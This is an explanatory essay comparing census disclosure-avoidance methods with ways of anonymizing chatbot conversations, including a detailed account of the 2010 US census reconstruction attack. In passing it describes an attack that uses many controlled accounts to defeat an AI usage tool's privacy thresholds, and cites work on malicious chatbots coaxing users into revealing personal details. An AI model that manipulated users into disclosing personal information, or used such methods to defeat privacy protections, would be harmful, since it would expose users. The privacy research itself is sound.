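Real tables overlap, so a figure hidden in one may be recoverable from another. McKenna (2019), in *A History of the U.S. Census Bureau's Disclosure Review Board*, recalls that in the early 1990s most staff on the business surveys still manually chose which cells to hide, under differing rules, and that none of them wanted to change. Software now chooses the cells, but hiding them still loses data. The Census Bureau's *Preliminary Research into Alternatives and Supplements to Differential Privacy* (2021) concluded that going back to the suppression rules of 1980 would significantly limit what the bureau could publish.

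The arithmetic works because the statistician knows every column of the table and every total a reader could subtract from, but a conversation has no columns or totals. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) point out in *A False Sense of Privacy* that people can phrase the same fact in many ways, so it is hard to define consistently which features of a text identify someone. Even if a company could list the identifying details in the BRCA1 conversation, it would not know which of them to count together. Many users ask about BRCA1, many work for small dental practices, and many have a sister who has had surgery. But ten such details form 1,023 combinations, and most of the larger ones would describe only one woman.

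Conversations have no totals, so a stranger can't work out a deleted detail by subtraction. But conversations repeat themselves, and the repetition can reveal what was deleted. If a company deletes "Hallam Dental", the text still mentions a dental employer with six staff, and the chatbot's reply probably mentions it again. For a table, software can work out the full range of values a hidden cell might take, so the agency can check that it has hidden enough, but nobody can do that calculation for a paragraph.

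### Thresholds on usage statistics

Thresholds work again if the company publishes counts and keeps the text private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this to study what people use Claude for. A model reads each conversation and answers a set question, such as what task the user wants done, leaving out private details. Software groups similar answers into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model then writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, and a final check removes any that still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues count facts about a 15-person business as private, so facts about Hallam Dental would count too. The woman's conversation would appear only as one of many requests to explain a genetic test. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, they found no cluster with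 private information.

Clio applies the same question to every conversation, which creates the fixed variable that free text lacks but also brings back the subtraction problem. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and, in 2026, let three outside research groups design studies with it. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a question that sorts 100 conversations by the user's frustration. The tool hides the "high" category because it holds too few users, but reports 70 per cent as low and 29 per cent as medium, so a reader can work out that exactly one was high. A census statistician would hide a second category to prevent this. Anthropic does not, and treats the recoverable figure as a privacy harm only if it leads someone to learn a fact about an identifiable person or group.

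That seems reasonable for frustration, though it would be riskier for a question about illness. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters and failed, although they linked one cluster to a particular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially in response. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found in tests on a local copy of Clio that someone who controls enough accounts can defeat such thresholds and learn a particular user's illness. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the reward. A census is less vulnerable to it because nobody can easily add households to a block.

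None of this protects training data, because Clio's safety comes from never showing anyone the conversations, and a model has to be trained on them directly. The nearest equivalent would be to delete rare conversations, for example those on any topic raised by fewer than 50 users. That rule would keep the BRCA1 conversation, including Joan Pruitt's name, because many people ask for help with genetic tests. It would also delete questions about uncommon diseases, which the model probably most needs in training. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in Clio, which cannot find rare but serious patterns of use. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the thresholds and the final check, and relies instead on restricting the results to a few authorised staff.

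### Coarsening and top-coding

Coarsening replaces a precise value with a broader one. The bureau's public microdata, for example, name no area with fewer than 100,000 people, and every category of a variable must cover at least 10,000 people or households nationwide. The bureau can trade geographic detail for detail about people. From the 2000 census it published a file on 5 per cent of the population with the usual minimum area, and a second file on 1 per cent that described people much more fully but named no area with fewer than 400,000 people.

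Top-coding does the same for extreme values. The bureau replaces the top 0.5 per cent of all values or the top 3 per cent of nonzero values, whichever gives the higher cut-off, with either the cut-off or an average of the values above it. If the bureau used a cut-off of $100,000 as the replacement, a lawyer earning $120,000 and a surgeon earning $900,000 would both appear at $100,000.

These techniques need a scale or a hierarchy, so that there is an obvious broader value to move to, such as from 37 to the range 35 to 39, or from a town to its county. They miss people whose details are unusual only in combination, such as the practising physician aged 15 that McKenna and Haubach mention. Neither the age nor the job is extreme, so the bureau has used noise to hide cases of this sort. Coarse figures can also reveal details when one is subtracted from another. If a customer orders a table for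 a neighbourhood slightly larger than a standard census area, the difference between the two may describe a few houses, so the bureau compares the boundaries by computer before it releases anything. The *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer*, from the Population Reference Bureau, a research organisation, points out that agencies have generally combined coarsening with other methods rather than relying on it as the main defence. The 2026 order relies on coarsening more than that record supports.

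A language model can coarsen text. It can turn "my sister, Joan Pruitt" into "a close relative", "last spring" into "recently", and "six staff" into "a small employer". The last change could remove a fact the answer depends on. In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act covers employers with 15 or more staff, so if the woman lives there, her protection at work depends on the number of staff. "Fewer than 15" would be a safe substitute, but only a rewriter that knew the law would choose it. The bureau picks its age bands once for a whole column, but a company would have to choose the level of detail separately for every fact in every conversation, according to what the user was asking. Top-coding is easier to copy, since a program can change "I am 97" to "I am over 90" with little harm to most answers.

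### Sampling

The public microdata from the census cover only a sample of households, so a neighbour who finds a record matching someone they know cannot be sure it is that person's. If 20 people in a region share the same age, job and family size, a 5 per cent sample would contain one of them on average, and a neighbour who thought they recognised him would have a 1 in 20 chance of being right. Sampling protects a person less if their description fits nobody else. There is a 95 per cent chance that this person is not in the file, but if they are, and the neighbour knows the description is unique, the neighbour can be sure whose record it is.

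Sampling also fails to protect the largest companies, because business surveys usually include all of them. These are the companies outsiders can most easily recognise.

A chatbot company could train on one user in twenty, which would expose 95 per cent fewer people. But most conversations with names in them identify a single person, as with the woman who fits a description nobody else does. If a model produced Joan Pruitt's name along with her operation, readers would not have to guess which of 20 people had the operation. Sampling would therefore protect only the users the company left out. The company would also have a reason to sample unevenly, as business surveys do. Conversations that users mark with a thumbs down show where the model fails, and a developer would want to keep all of them.

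### Swapping

For the 1990 census, software selected a small sample of households and matched each with a household elsewhere that had similar housing and the same numbers of people by race, Hispanic origin and broad age group. It then swapped their data. It swapped a larger share of households in small blocks, where people were easier to pick out. Later versions targeted households with unusual combinations of answers and matched them on the numbers of adults and children. A swap between two towns in the same county alters the towns' figures but not the county's.

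Swapping protects people by making some published records false, occasionally in conspicuous ways. PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* reports that the bureau's 2010 data exchanged a white couple living on Liberty Island, New York, with an Asian household. Careless swaps can also produce absurd records, and McKenna and Haubach warn against giving a clerk a brain surgeon's income. Swapping doesn't work for institutions, because an agency can't sensibly exchange a nursing home's residents for a dormitory's students. The bureau abandoned swapping after its own staff attacked the swapped 2010 tables, and it concluded from its 2021 research that extending the 2010 method would not have fixed the problem at any swapping rate.

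A company could swap names and places between conversations, but this would be worse than the census version in one respect. Census records carry no names, so a false record harms only accuracy. If Joan Pruitt's name replaced a cancer patient's in another conversation, the text would make a false statement about a real person, which a model might learn and repeat. Invented names would avoid this. They also have an advantage over blanks, because if the software misses a real name, a reader cannot tell it from the fakes around it.

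The matching is harder to copy. The bureau can find a similar household because every household answered the same questions, but the BRCA1 conversation has no obvious match. The new details would also have to agree with the rest of the text. If the company moved the woman from Ohio to Scotland, the chatbot's explanation of employment law would become wrong. Swapping's main advantage is that it keeps totals for larger areas exact, which doesn't help a company that publishes no totals. The company could still replace names and places, but that would not hide the employer with six staff.

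### Noise on business figures

One company may account for most of a business total, so hiding small counts is not enough. The bureau also hides a total if a reader could use it to estimate any company's figure to within p per cent, and it keeps p secret. In 1996 the bureau's confidentiality staff introduced an alternative, which Evans, Zayatz and Slanta published in 1998. Before anyone adds up the figures, software multiplies each company's data by a random number close to, say, 1.1 or 0.9 (the real percentages are confidential). A total that contains only one company is then wrong by about 10 per cent. In a total of 100 companies of similar size the errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 10/√100, or 1 per cent. All the branches of one company get multipliers on the same side of 1, because otherwise the errors would cancel across its branches and expose the company's figure.

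Adding noise lets the bureau fill every cell in a table while rows and columns still add up to their totals. The bureau first approved the method for the Commodity Flow Survey, which tracks shipments of goods, and later adopted it for several other business products. The method depends on correct programming. For one data product in 2010, the Disclosure Review Board, the committee that clears releases, ordered random noise, but a programmer added systematic noise instead. This biased the estimates, and the bureau learned of the mistake from its users.

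The 2026 order ended the practice without a replacement. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, warned in *A new threat to economic data* that the Census Bureau's detailed figures on hiring and earnings by industry, place and type of worker depend on noise. The bureau's *Data Privacy on Businesses & the Economy* now carries a notice that its guidance is out of date and that the bureau is evaluating alternatives.

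A company could multiply each number in its conversations by about 1.1 or 0.9. Hallam Dental would then have seven staff, and a 10 mg dose would become 11 mg. These errors would not cancel, because nobody adds up the doses in a set of conversations, and the model would learn the wrong dose. Multiplying also cannot hide details that aren't numbers, such as a gene or a sister. Training does, however, add up the small adjustments that each example makes to the model's parameters, and differentially private training adds noise to that sum. So hiding one contributor inside a noisy total does carry over to language models, but only after the text has been turned into numbers.

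### Synthetic data and rewritten chats

Abowd, then at Cornell University, introduced the Census Bureau's Disclosure Review Board to synthetic data in 2003, and the bureau later used it to protect the privacy of people in nursing homes, prisons and dormitories. Software finds unique records, removes the answers that make them unique, and replaces those answers with values from a statistical model of the real data.

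Two other products rely more heavily on synthetic data. The SIPP Synthetic Beta links the Survey of Income and Program Participation, a household survey, to tax and benefit records, and replaces almost every variable except sex and the first recorded marriage link with synthetic values. OnTheMap, an online map of where people live and work, uses synthetic data for home addresses and noise for workplaces.

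If the statistician's model for a synthetic file omits a connection between disability and earnings, researchers will not find one in the file. The SIPP Synthetic Beta therefore has a validation process that lets researchers check results against the real records. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that the product and its validation process are exempt from the 2026 order. A model that fits the real records too closely starts to reproduce the data it was meant to replace.

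A company could follow the same recipe by training a model on real conversations and having it write new ones. Xin and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, a small early language model, on medical notes and on real ChatGPT conversations. Their simulated attacker knew three facts about a person, in paraphrase, and searched the synthetic text for the closest match. The attacker could still infer 48 per cent of the original information, compared with 74 per cent for medical notes from which a commercial tool had only removed identifiers. Some of the 48 per cent is probably coincidence, since medical notes have many facts in common and the scoring counted any fact that the matched text supported, but generating new text did not by itself make it private.

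The other approach is to have a model rewrite each conversation. Companies can do this easily, but it is further from what the agencies do. The agencies' statisticians draw new values from a model of everyone's answers, whereas a rewriting model starts from one person's words and may keep anything it was not told to change.

In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI measured how much the instructions matter. They generated 5,000 artificial patient records and added 100 more, each containing an invented drug name that appeared in no other patient's record. They repeated some of the added records up to 64 times. Then they had a model rewrite all the records, trained two other models on the rewritten versions, and measured how readily those models produced the invented drug names.

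One instruction was to preserve every medical fact. In the paper's example, the resulting paraphrase kept the patient's name, birth date and street address, and the made-up drug Mabsartinib. The other instruction was to replace any rare detail that could help identify the patient with a plausible fictional one, and that rewrite changed all four. Models trained on the second type of rewrite leaked less and, on average, predicted medical records better. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, the protection held even for records repeated 64 times. Removing only names and addresses protected the drug names hardly better than training on the originals.

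This is the best evidence that any of the older ideas can work on text, but it comes from an easy case. Each record listed the same fields, and the researchers tested for one planted secret in a predictable place. In a conversation, the identifying facts are scattered over many messages. The replacement details can also be wrong. In the example, the rewriter substituted imatinib, a leukaemia drug, in the record of a patient whose only listed problems were high blood pressure and tooth decay. This is the same kind of error as giving the clerk a brain surgeon's income, and a model trained on many such records could learn false medical information. Zhao and colleagues also stress that rewriting gives no formal guarantee, so a company can know only that the attacks it tried have failed.

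Rewriters also miss private details. *Privasis* (2026) tested leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, on removing specified private details from records. The models removed everything they should have from 64 to 70 per cent of ordinary records, but on a harder set the leading models did so for only 10 to 13 per cent. They handled more than 90 per cent of the individual details correctly, but one missed detail can expose the whole record. If a model removes each of five details 93 per cent of the time, it removes all five only about 70 per cent of the time (0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70). Today's models are probably better at this, since Zhao and colleagues found that more capable rewriters generally leaked less.

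Zhao and colleagues had a language model rate the rewrites for privacy, and its ratings closely tracked how well the trained models later kept the planted drug names private (a correlation of 0.89). A company could therefore use such ratings to reject leaky rewrites before training on them. The judge's quality ratings did not help, because the rewrites it rated higher tended to produce less capable models.

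In the BRCA1 conversation, a good rewriter would give the sister and the dental practice new names, change the number of staff from six to eight, and keep the gene, since many people ask about it. A neighbour who read the result would have no real practice to look up. The rewriter would coarsen details, replace names and generate synthetic detail in one step, which no agency method does for text.

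### Which methods transfer

As protection for text that will train a public model, the methods rate as follows.

| Agency method | Counterpart for conversations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and suppression | Minimum numbers of users; dropping rare conversations | Transfers to published usage statistics, but not to training text |
| Coarsening and top-coding | Vaguer ages, dates, places and employers | Transfers in part: it works for numbers, but the right level of detail depends on the question |
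| Sampling | Training on a random subset of users | Transfers in part: fewer people are exposed, but those included are no safer |
| Swapping | Exchanging names and places between conversations | Does not transfer, though invented names are useful |
| Multiplicative noise | Altering the numbers in the text | Does not transfer to text |
| Synthetic data | Model-written rewrites | Transfers in part: leakage falls if the rewriter must replace rare details, but without a guarantee |

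## How much did the 2010 US census tables reveal?

The Census Bureau stopped swapping because its own staff had attacked the swapped 2010 tables, and statisticians still disagree about what the attack proved. The attack tested the bureau's decades-old assumption that tables of totals are safer than the records behind them.

The Census Bureau's 2010 rules assumed that outsiders could not work back from its tables to the records behind them. The bureau made its tables and its public microdata from the same file of swapped records, but it set a minimum population only for areas named in the microdata. The microdata covered only a 10 per cent sample, while the tables covered everyone, down to blocks with one resident. The tables' documentation advised readers not to assume that a cell of one or two revealed anything about a specific person, because records had been swapped. Abowd, Adams and colleagues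 (2023) point out in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* that every major textbook on disclosure control recommended separate methods for tables and microdata. But if outsiders could reconstruct the records, the bureau had in effect published a file that its own rules prohibited, with a record for every person in the country and the block where each one lived.

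### What Dinur and Nissim proved

Seven years before the census, Dinur and Nissim (2003) showed in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* that enough totals will give away the records unless the totals contain substantial errors. In their model, each person in a database has a secret that is either 0 or 1, such as whether they have a certain illness. An agency will tell anyone how many people in a given group have the illness, but to protect them it may get each answer wrong by up to E people. An attacker asks about every possible group and then picks any list of secrets that fits all the answers. However the agency chooses its errors, the attacker's list satisfies

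number of people listed wrongly ≤ 4E

If the database holds 100 people and the answers are wrong by up to 5, the attacker learns the truth about at least 80 of them.

Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) explain the proof in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*. If a list is wrong about more than 4E people, it marks either more than 2E ill people as healthy or more than 2E healthy people as ill. In the first case, one of the groups the attacker asked about consists of exactly those ill people. The true count for that group is more than 2E, so the agency's answer must be more than E. The list implies a count of zero, which is more than E away from the answer, so the attacker rejects it. The other case works the same way. The attacker doesn't need to know which group exposes a bad list, because they asked about every group.

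A hundred people form about 10³⁰ groups, so nobody could carry out this attack in full. Dinur and Nissim also found a practical version. It needs a number of random questions roughly proportional to the size of the database, and it works if the errors are well below the square root of that size. Standard software can find the solution.

The bureau had added no errors after swapping, so the 2010 tables were exact totals of the swapped file. But readers could see totals only for groups the bureau chose, such as women aged 55 to 59 in a particular block, and not for random groups. The theorem therefore gave the bureau a reason to test its tables but did not establish what the test would find.

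### Rebuilding one block

For some blocks, a reader can reconstruct residents' records from the published tables without software. In 2010 one block in Yankton, South Dakota, had only one resident, whose description is split across three tables. One gives his race as White, another gives his sex and an age of 25 to 29, and a third shows that he is not Hispanic.

A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, takes a little more work. It had 16 residents, of whom four were White and twelve Black, and none were Hispanic. One table counts all residents by sex and age group, and another does the same for White residents alone. Nobody in the block was of any other race, so subtracting the second table from the first gives the Black residents:

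| Residents | All | White | Black (by subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Males aged 1, 17, 30–34, 45–49 and 55–59 (one of each) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Men aged 67–69 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Women aged 18, 30–34, 35–39 and 45–49 (one of each) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Women aged 55–59 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Women aged 70–74 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Women aged 75–79 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 12 |

Only one set of 16 records fits these tables. The block had one man aged 67 to 69, and his record shows him as White and not Hispanic. Anyone who knows his name, address and age can attach that record to him. A guess based on his neighbours would have been wrong, since 12 of the other 15 residents are Black. The remaining doubt is that the bureau may have swapped his household's record for one from somewhere else.

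### Reconstruction, matching and confirmation

To reconstruct records for the whole country, the bureau's researchers treated each published count as an equation and used commercial optimisation software to find records that satisfied all the equations at once. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables, about 5 billion of the 150 billion published statistics. Each record gave a person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not). The block tables give age in 38 groups, with single years up to 21 and then mostly bands of two to five years.

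Several sets of records might fit the same tables, so the researchers calculated, for each block, the largest share of records that could differ between any two of these sets. That share was zero in 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, meaning only one set of records fit their tables. Because the calculation uses only public data, an attacker could also tell which blocks they had rebuilt exactly. Nationally, no more than 20.1 per cent of records could differ. More tables would narrow the possibilities further. An earlier run with 32 sets of tables had uniquely determined the records of 83 million people, and two more sets added 14 million.

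These figures compare the rebuilt records with the swapped file. When checked against people's actual answers, 91.9 per cent of the rebuilt records matched if age only had to fall in the correct group, and 46.6 per cent matched if age had to be correct to the year. Both sides in the later argument could therefore cite a figure that supported them.

Rebuilt records carry no names, so even a perfect reconstruction exposes nobody if the attacker cannot tell whose record is whose. To add names, an attacker needs an outside list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, and looks for people on it who share a block, sex and age with a rebuilt record. The bureau calls each match a putative reidentification. The match gives the attacker a name with a race and ethnicity attached, but both may be wrong. Confirming them means checking that person's real census answers. *Differential privacy and noisy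 confidentiality concepts for European population statistics*, a 2020 paper, therefore treats the success rates of reconstruction and matching as separate quantities.

The researchers tried two outside lists. One combined data that the bureau had bought from four commercial providers around 2010. Only 37 per cent of its records agreed with the census on a person's block, sex and age group. The other list came from the census's own confidential file, with race and ethnicity removed, and stood in for the best information any attacker could have. With the commercial list, the attack produced 166 million names and was right about the race and ethnicity of 68 million of them. With the census list, it produced 268 million names and was right about 209 million.

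### The critics' case

Abowd had published similar totals in court declarations in 2021. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) summarises them as showing that as many as 179 million people, or 58 per cent of the population, were correctly reidentified.

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper replied that the bureau's test was like a clinical trial without a control group. In a reasonably large block, several people are likely to share a sex and a similar age, so even an invented record will often match someone. Most residents of a block also tend to be the same race, so the invented record will often be right about that too. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated random records and concluded that chance would produce most of the bureau's matches. In a later defence of the paper, Ruggles added that an investigator would give up on realising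 that most of the reconstructed data were wrong.

Paul Francis, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, tested a simpler rule on published census data in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022). He guessed that every resident had the most common race and ethnicity in their block. This was right for 75 per cent of people on average, the same accuracy as the bureau's attack in its best case. Francis needed only a person's address, while the bureau's attacker also had to know their age and sex. His rule also worked on 2010 data that the bureau had reprocessed with its new method for 2020. Francis didn't regard this as a breach, since the bureau intends its data to show what neighbourhoods are like. He concluded that the bureau had measured privacy wrongly, and that there was no compelling evidence that the new method was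 needed.

Muralidhar objected that the reconstruction was not unique. He took the 338 men aged 25 to 29 in one census tract in Laramie County, Wyoming. Thirteen were Black and not Hispanic, and the tract tables show that one was 25, seven were 26, two were 27, two were 28 and one was 29. The block tables show where the thirteen lived but not each man's exact age. There are 13 × 792 × 10 × 3 = 308,880 ways to distribute the ages, and all of them fit the published data.

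He then produced ten reconstructions for the 338 men and matched each to a list of names he had made up, since he could not use the census's own. Each reconstruction found a name for about four in five of the men, close to the bureau's national rate. But on average, any two reconstructions gave the same record the same name only 16 per cent of the time, and no record got the same name in all ten. One block had ten men in this age group, four of them Black and not Hispanic, and all ten men were listed as Black in at least one reconstruction. An attacker who made only one reconstruction would not have seen that the results varied.

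Critics also called the stronger version of the attack circular, because the bureau took names and ages from its confidential file, matched them to records derived from that file, and checked the results against the file again. Outsiders could not do the first or last step, and Muralidhar complained that they could not verify the results either.

A match also proves little if several people in the block fit the description. Abowd and colleagues report that 44 per cent of people were the only one of their sex and age in their block, so more than half shared both with someone else there.

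The bureau's timing made its case look weaker. Abowd and colleagues acknowledge that it decided in 2018 to change its method based on the reconstruction alone, before it had finished studying reidentification. The European paper quotes the reconstruction researchers' early conclusion that "the risk of reidentification is small". Ruggles (2024), in *When Privacy Protection Goes Wrong*, traces how the bureau's rationale changed.

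### The bureau's replies

The bureau's side came to agree with Francis that a correct guess based on a neighbourhood does not by itself expose a person's answers. Abowd and colleagues use the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7 per cent of residents identified as White alone in 2020. Anyone who guesses that a particular resident is White will almost certainly be right, but they would be just as confident if she had never answered the census. Her answers are exposed only if the tables let someone infer something they could not have inferred without her record.

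This test focuses on people who differ from their neighbours. Suppose a block has nine White residents and one Asian resident. Guessing that everyone is White is 90 per cent accurate but always wrong about the Asian resident. If an attacker gets that resident's race right, the information must have come from the resident's own census form. An average over everyone hides this because it mostly reflects the nine easy cases.

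So Abowd and colleagues looked at the people most at risk. These residents lived in blocks with only one possible reconstruction, were the only person of their sex and age group there, and had a race or ethnicity different from the block's most common one. There were 3.36 million of them. The results for this group are very different from the national ones:

| People tested | Outside list | Matched to a record | Race and ethnicity correct | Accuracy of the attack | Accuracy of guessing the block's majority |
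|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Commercial | 166.1 million | 68.5 million | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| Everyone | Census's own | 267.8 million | 208.5 million | 77.9% | 76.6% |
| Most at risk | Commercial | 587,000 | 560,000 | 95.4% | 3.3% |
| Most at risk | Census's own | 2.42 million | 2.30 million | 95.2% | 2.5% |

The critics were right about the population as a whole. Guessing the majority race did slightly better than the attack with commercial data and almost as well as the attack with perfect data. For the people most at risk, however, that guess almost always failed, while the attack almost always succeeded. Guessing each race as often as it occurs in the block was right about them only 20 per cent of the time, so chance cannot explain the gap. Abowd and colleagues also dispute Ruggles and Van Riper's simulation because it let one person match many invented records, while the bureau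 used each record only once.

The paper's summary overstates this result as 95 per cent accuracy for 3.4 million people. The attack matched 2.42 million of the 3.36 million, and was correct for 95 per cent of those. The swapped file itself also yielded only 2.42 million matches, so swapping had protected more than a quarter of the group, but it had little effect on the rest. When the researchers experimentally swapped half of all homes in the country, the attack was still 78 per cent accurate for this group. The method the bureau adopted for 2020 cut its accuracy to about 22 per cent.

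### Which objections survive

Muralidhar is right that the tables do not determine exact ages, but they do determine age groups, which is enough to match a person who is alone in one. In his Wyoming test, 26 of the 338 men were the only man aged 25 to 29 in their block. Each of them sometimes failed to match because Muralidhar, following the bureau's original method, required ages to agree within a year. If he had matched by age group, as the final paper does, each man would have matched the only record that could be his. The ten men who shared a block would still be as hard to identify as Muralidhar found. Abowd and colleagues claim near-certainty only about people who are alone in their group, so the two findings are compatible.

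Muralidhar also remarks that anyone could have rebuilt records from the 2010 tables, or even the 2000 tables, without special software. He uses this to dispute the bureau's claim that new computing power had created the danger. But it supports the bureau's more basic point, because if the tables were that easy to turn back into records, the bureau had no reason to protect tables and records differently.

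The final paper only partly answers the charge of circularity. An attacker can identify the exactly reconstructed blocks from public data, and the test with a commercial list shows that the attack does not depend on the census's own names. But the researchers used the confidential file to select the people most at risk, because it showed whose true answers differed from the majority. In the commercial test, they also kept only people whom the list placed in the right block. A real attacker with that list could not tell these people apart from the many whose listed address was wrong, so would be right less than 95 per cent of the time. Abowd and colleagues suggest that an attacker could estimate accuracy with a small survey, and add that the bureau has now published the accuracy figures itself.

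The attack covered only race and ethnicity, which many people do not hide. Revealing race can still matter when the person is a child, because commercial databases often lack information about children. Abowd and colleagues argue that the same technique could reveal whether a couple is in a same-sex marriage, whether a child is adopted, or whether a household exceeds the occupancy limit in its lease. This is plausible because the bureau also published tables about households, but the researchers only sketched this extension and did not run it.

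Nobody has documented a real victim, and simulated attacks do not count as documented cases. In *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023) argue that the lack of documented cases proves little, because the bureau's policy is generally not to confirm whether a suspected breach was real, and one major supplier of census microdata forbids its users even to allege that they have identified someone. They also quote a state demographer who recalled that building a file of individual records from census tables was possible but "just a pain in the neck". The demographer wanted the file for ordinary planning work, but the remark shows that people outside the bureau knew how to build one.

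The firmest evidence concerns about 2.3 million people, less than 1 per cent of the population and a small fraction of the 179 million in Abowd's court declaration. The number would probably grow if an attacker used more of the tables. Abowd and colleagues also found nearly 24 million people who differed from the majority in blocks of fewer than 100 people, and about whom the attack was right more than half the time. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, a 2024 paper from the critics' side, welcomes the bureau's change of measure but says nobody knows what the bureau would have done had it understood the original results correctly. That is a fair objection to the 2018 decision, but the 2010 tables still revealed confidential answers that swapping should have protected.

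### What an AI company would have to test

The bureau had warnings before it published the 2010 tables. Dinur and Nissim's theorem was already seven years old. Abowd and Hawes record that the committee that approved the release noted that "the problem of block population size and disclosure avoidance is real" and deferred it to the planning for 2020. The bureau began experimenting with alternatives in 2016, and on July 30, 2018, Abowd described the problem at a statistics conference in Vancouver in his talk *Staring-Down the Database Reconstruction Theorem*. By then the tables had been public for years, and the bureau could not recall the copies.

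An AI company could make the same mistake by judging whether its products are safe by their form. Its privacy staff might guard stored chats strictly but treat a trained model as safe because it consists of parameters, or a usage report as safe because it contains only percentages. The bureau's experience suggests testing each product before release to see what a determined stranger could work out from it, both alone and combined with the company's earlier releases.

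The argument over the attack also shows that testers running such a test should compare the model's replies with those of a model trained without the conversation. Otherwise, they could repeat the bureau's early error and count lucky guesses as disclosures. Suppose they ask about Joan Pruitt, the sister in the BRCA1 conversation. If the model replies that ovarian cancer can run in families, the reply exposes nobody, because the model would have learned that without the conversation. If it says that she had surgery last spring, the testers should find out whether the other model would say the same.

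Companies should also report results separately for users whose conversations are unlike anyone else's. Even with perfect outside data, the bureau's attack beat guessing by no more than one percentage point across the whole population, but it was right about 95 per cent of the people it matched in the group most at risk. A similarly small advantage across all users would therefore not show that a company's model is safe.

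## Can a conversation be made anonymous?

The Census Bureau's researchers attached names to reconstructed census records by matching each person's block, sex and age. Agencies have long based their protections on similar short lists. They decide which columns of a file an outsider could find elsewhere, such as age, sex, place and occupation, then coarsen those columns and leave most of the other answers alone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's calculation that zip code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans. US health privacy law also uses a list. A hospital may treat a record as de-identified if it removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and most dates, and knows of no way the rest could identify the patient.

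Companies that remove identifying details from chats apply the same idea to words instead of columns. This works only if a list can cover everything identifying that people say about themselves.

### How software finds identifiers

Pattern rules are the oldest method. A rule for US phone numbers matches three digits, then three, then four, with or without punctuation. A rule for payment cards matches a long run of digits and applies an arithmetic check that valid card numbers pass and nine out of ten random numbers fail. Rules are fast and easy to inspect, but they miss a phone number spelled out in words and cannot distinguish a surname from other capitalised words.

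Trained taggers fill part of that gap. People label each word in many thousands of sentences as part of a person's name, a place, an organisation or none of these. A program then learns to estimate the probability of each label from the word and its neighbours, so it can treat Florence as a person in "Florence rang me" and as a city in "we flew to Florence". The operator chooses how probable a label must be before the tagger deletes the word. A lower threshold catches more names but also deletes more harmless words. At any threshold, the tagger can find only the categories it was trained on, which often leave out jobs, illnesses and family events.

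A language model can anonymize text by following an instruction instead of a fixed set of categories. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a procedure for interview transcripts in which a model identifies the main topic, then the phrases, or combinations of phrases, that someone could search for online to find the speaker. The model keeps the details that bear on the topic and makes the others more general. A careful human editor would do much the same, but the procedure depends on the model's guess about what a stranger could look up. In the *Privasis* tests, strong models also often left in at least one detail they should have removed.

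### A chat with no name in it

In another invented chat, a man says he plays the organ at two churches in a Scottish town of 8,000 people, which he names, and teaches a few pupils. He has multiple sclerosis, his left foot has begun to lag on the pedals, and he asks what he could try "outwith surgery". No pattern rule matches anything in this message. A tagger would delete the town's name and probably nothing else.

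Suppose the town has four organists and one person in 300 has multiple sclerosis, or about 27 people in the town. Neither his job nor his diagnosis identifies him on its own. But there is only about a 1 per cent chance that any of the other three organists also has the disease, so the two facts together almost certainly describe him alone, and the churches probably print his name in their newsletters.

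Even if the tagger deletes the town, the word "outwith" suggests that the writer is Scottish, because few other people use it to mean "outside". If Scotland has 1,000 organists, about three of them have multiple sclerosis, and perhaps only one of those plays at two churches and takes pupils. Sometimes the language of a chat is enough to identify the writer. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) describes a benchmark for linking chats to the people who wrote them. One of its datasets covers 146 programmers, and the benchmark's designers considered non-English chats so rare in that dataset that the language would reveal who wrote them.

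Career dates can also identify someone. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) gives the made-up example of someone who finished a PhD in 2015, went straight into a postdoctoral job and became an assistant professor in 2018. A placeholder hides the university's name, but academics commonly publish this sequence of dates on their web pages.

### AOL's searches and Australia's medical bills

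In August 2006 the internet company AOL posted about 20 million web searches by some 650,000 customers for researchers to use. It had replaced each customer's screen name with a single number, so anyone could read everything one person had searched for over three months. Customer 4417749 had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people named Arnold. Reporters at The New York Times traced the searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed they were hers when a reporter read some of them to her. AOL withdrew the file within days, but other people had already copied it. The case shows that someone can be identified this way, but one case is little evidence of how many of the 650,000 customers were as easy to find.

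Australia's Department of Health made a similar mistake with data that contained no free text. In August 2016 it published medical billing and prescription records for about 2.9 million people, a 10 per cent sample of the population. It had encrypted the identity numbers of patients and doctors and shifted the dates slightly. Chris Culnane and two colleagues at the University of Melbourne soon worked out how to decrypt the doctors' numbers, and the department took the file down.

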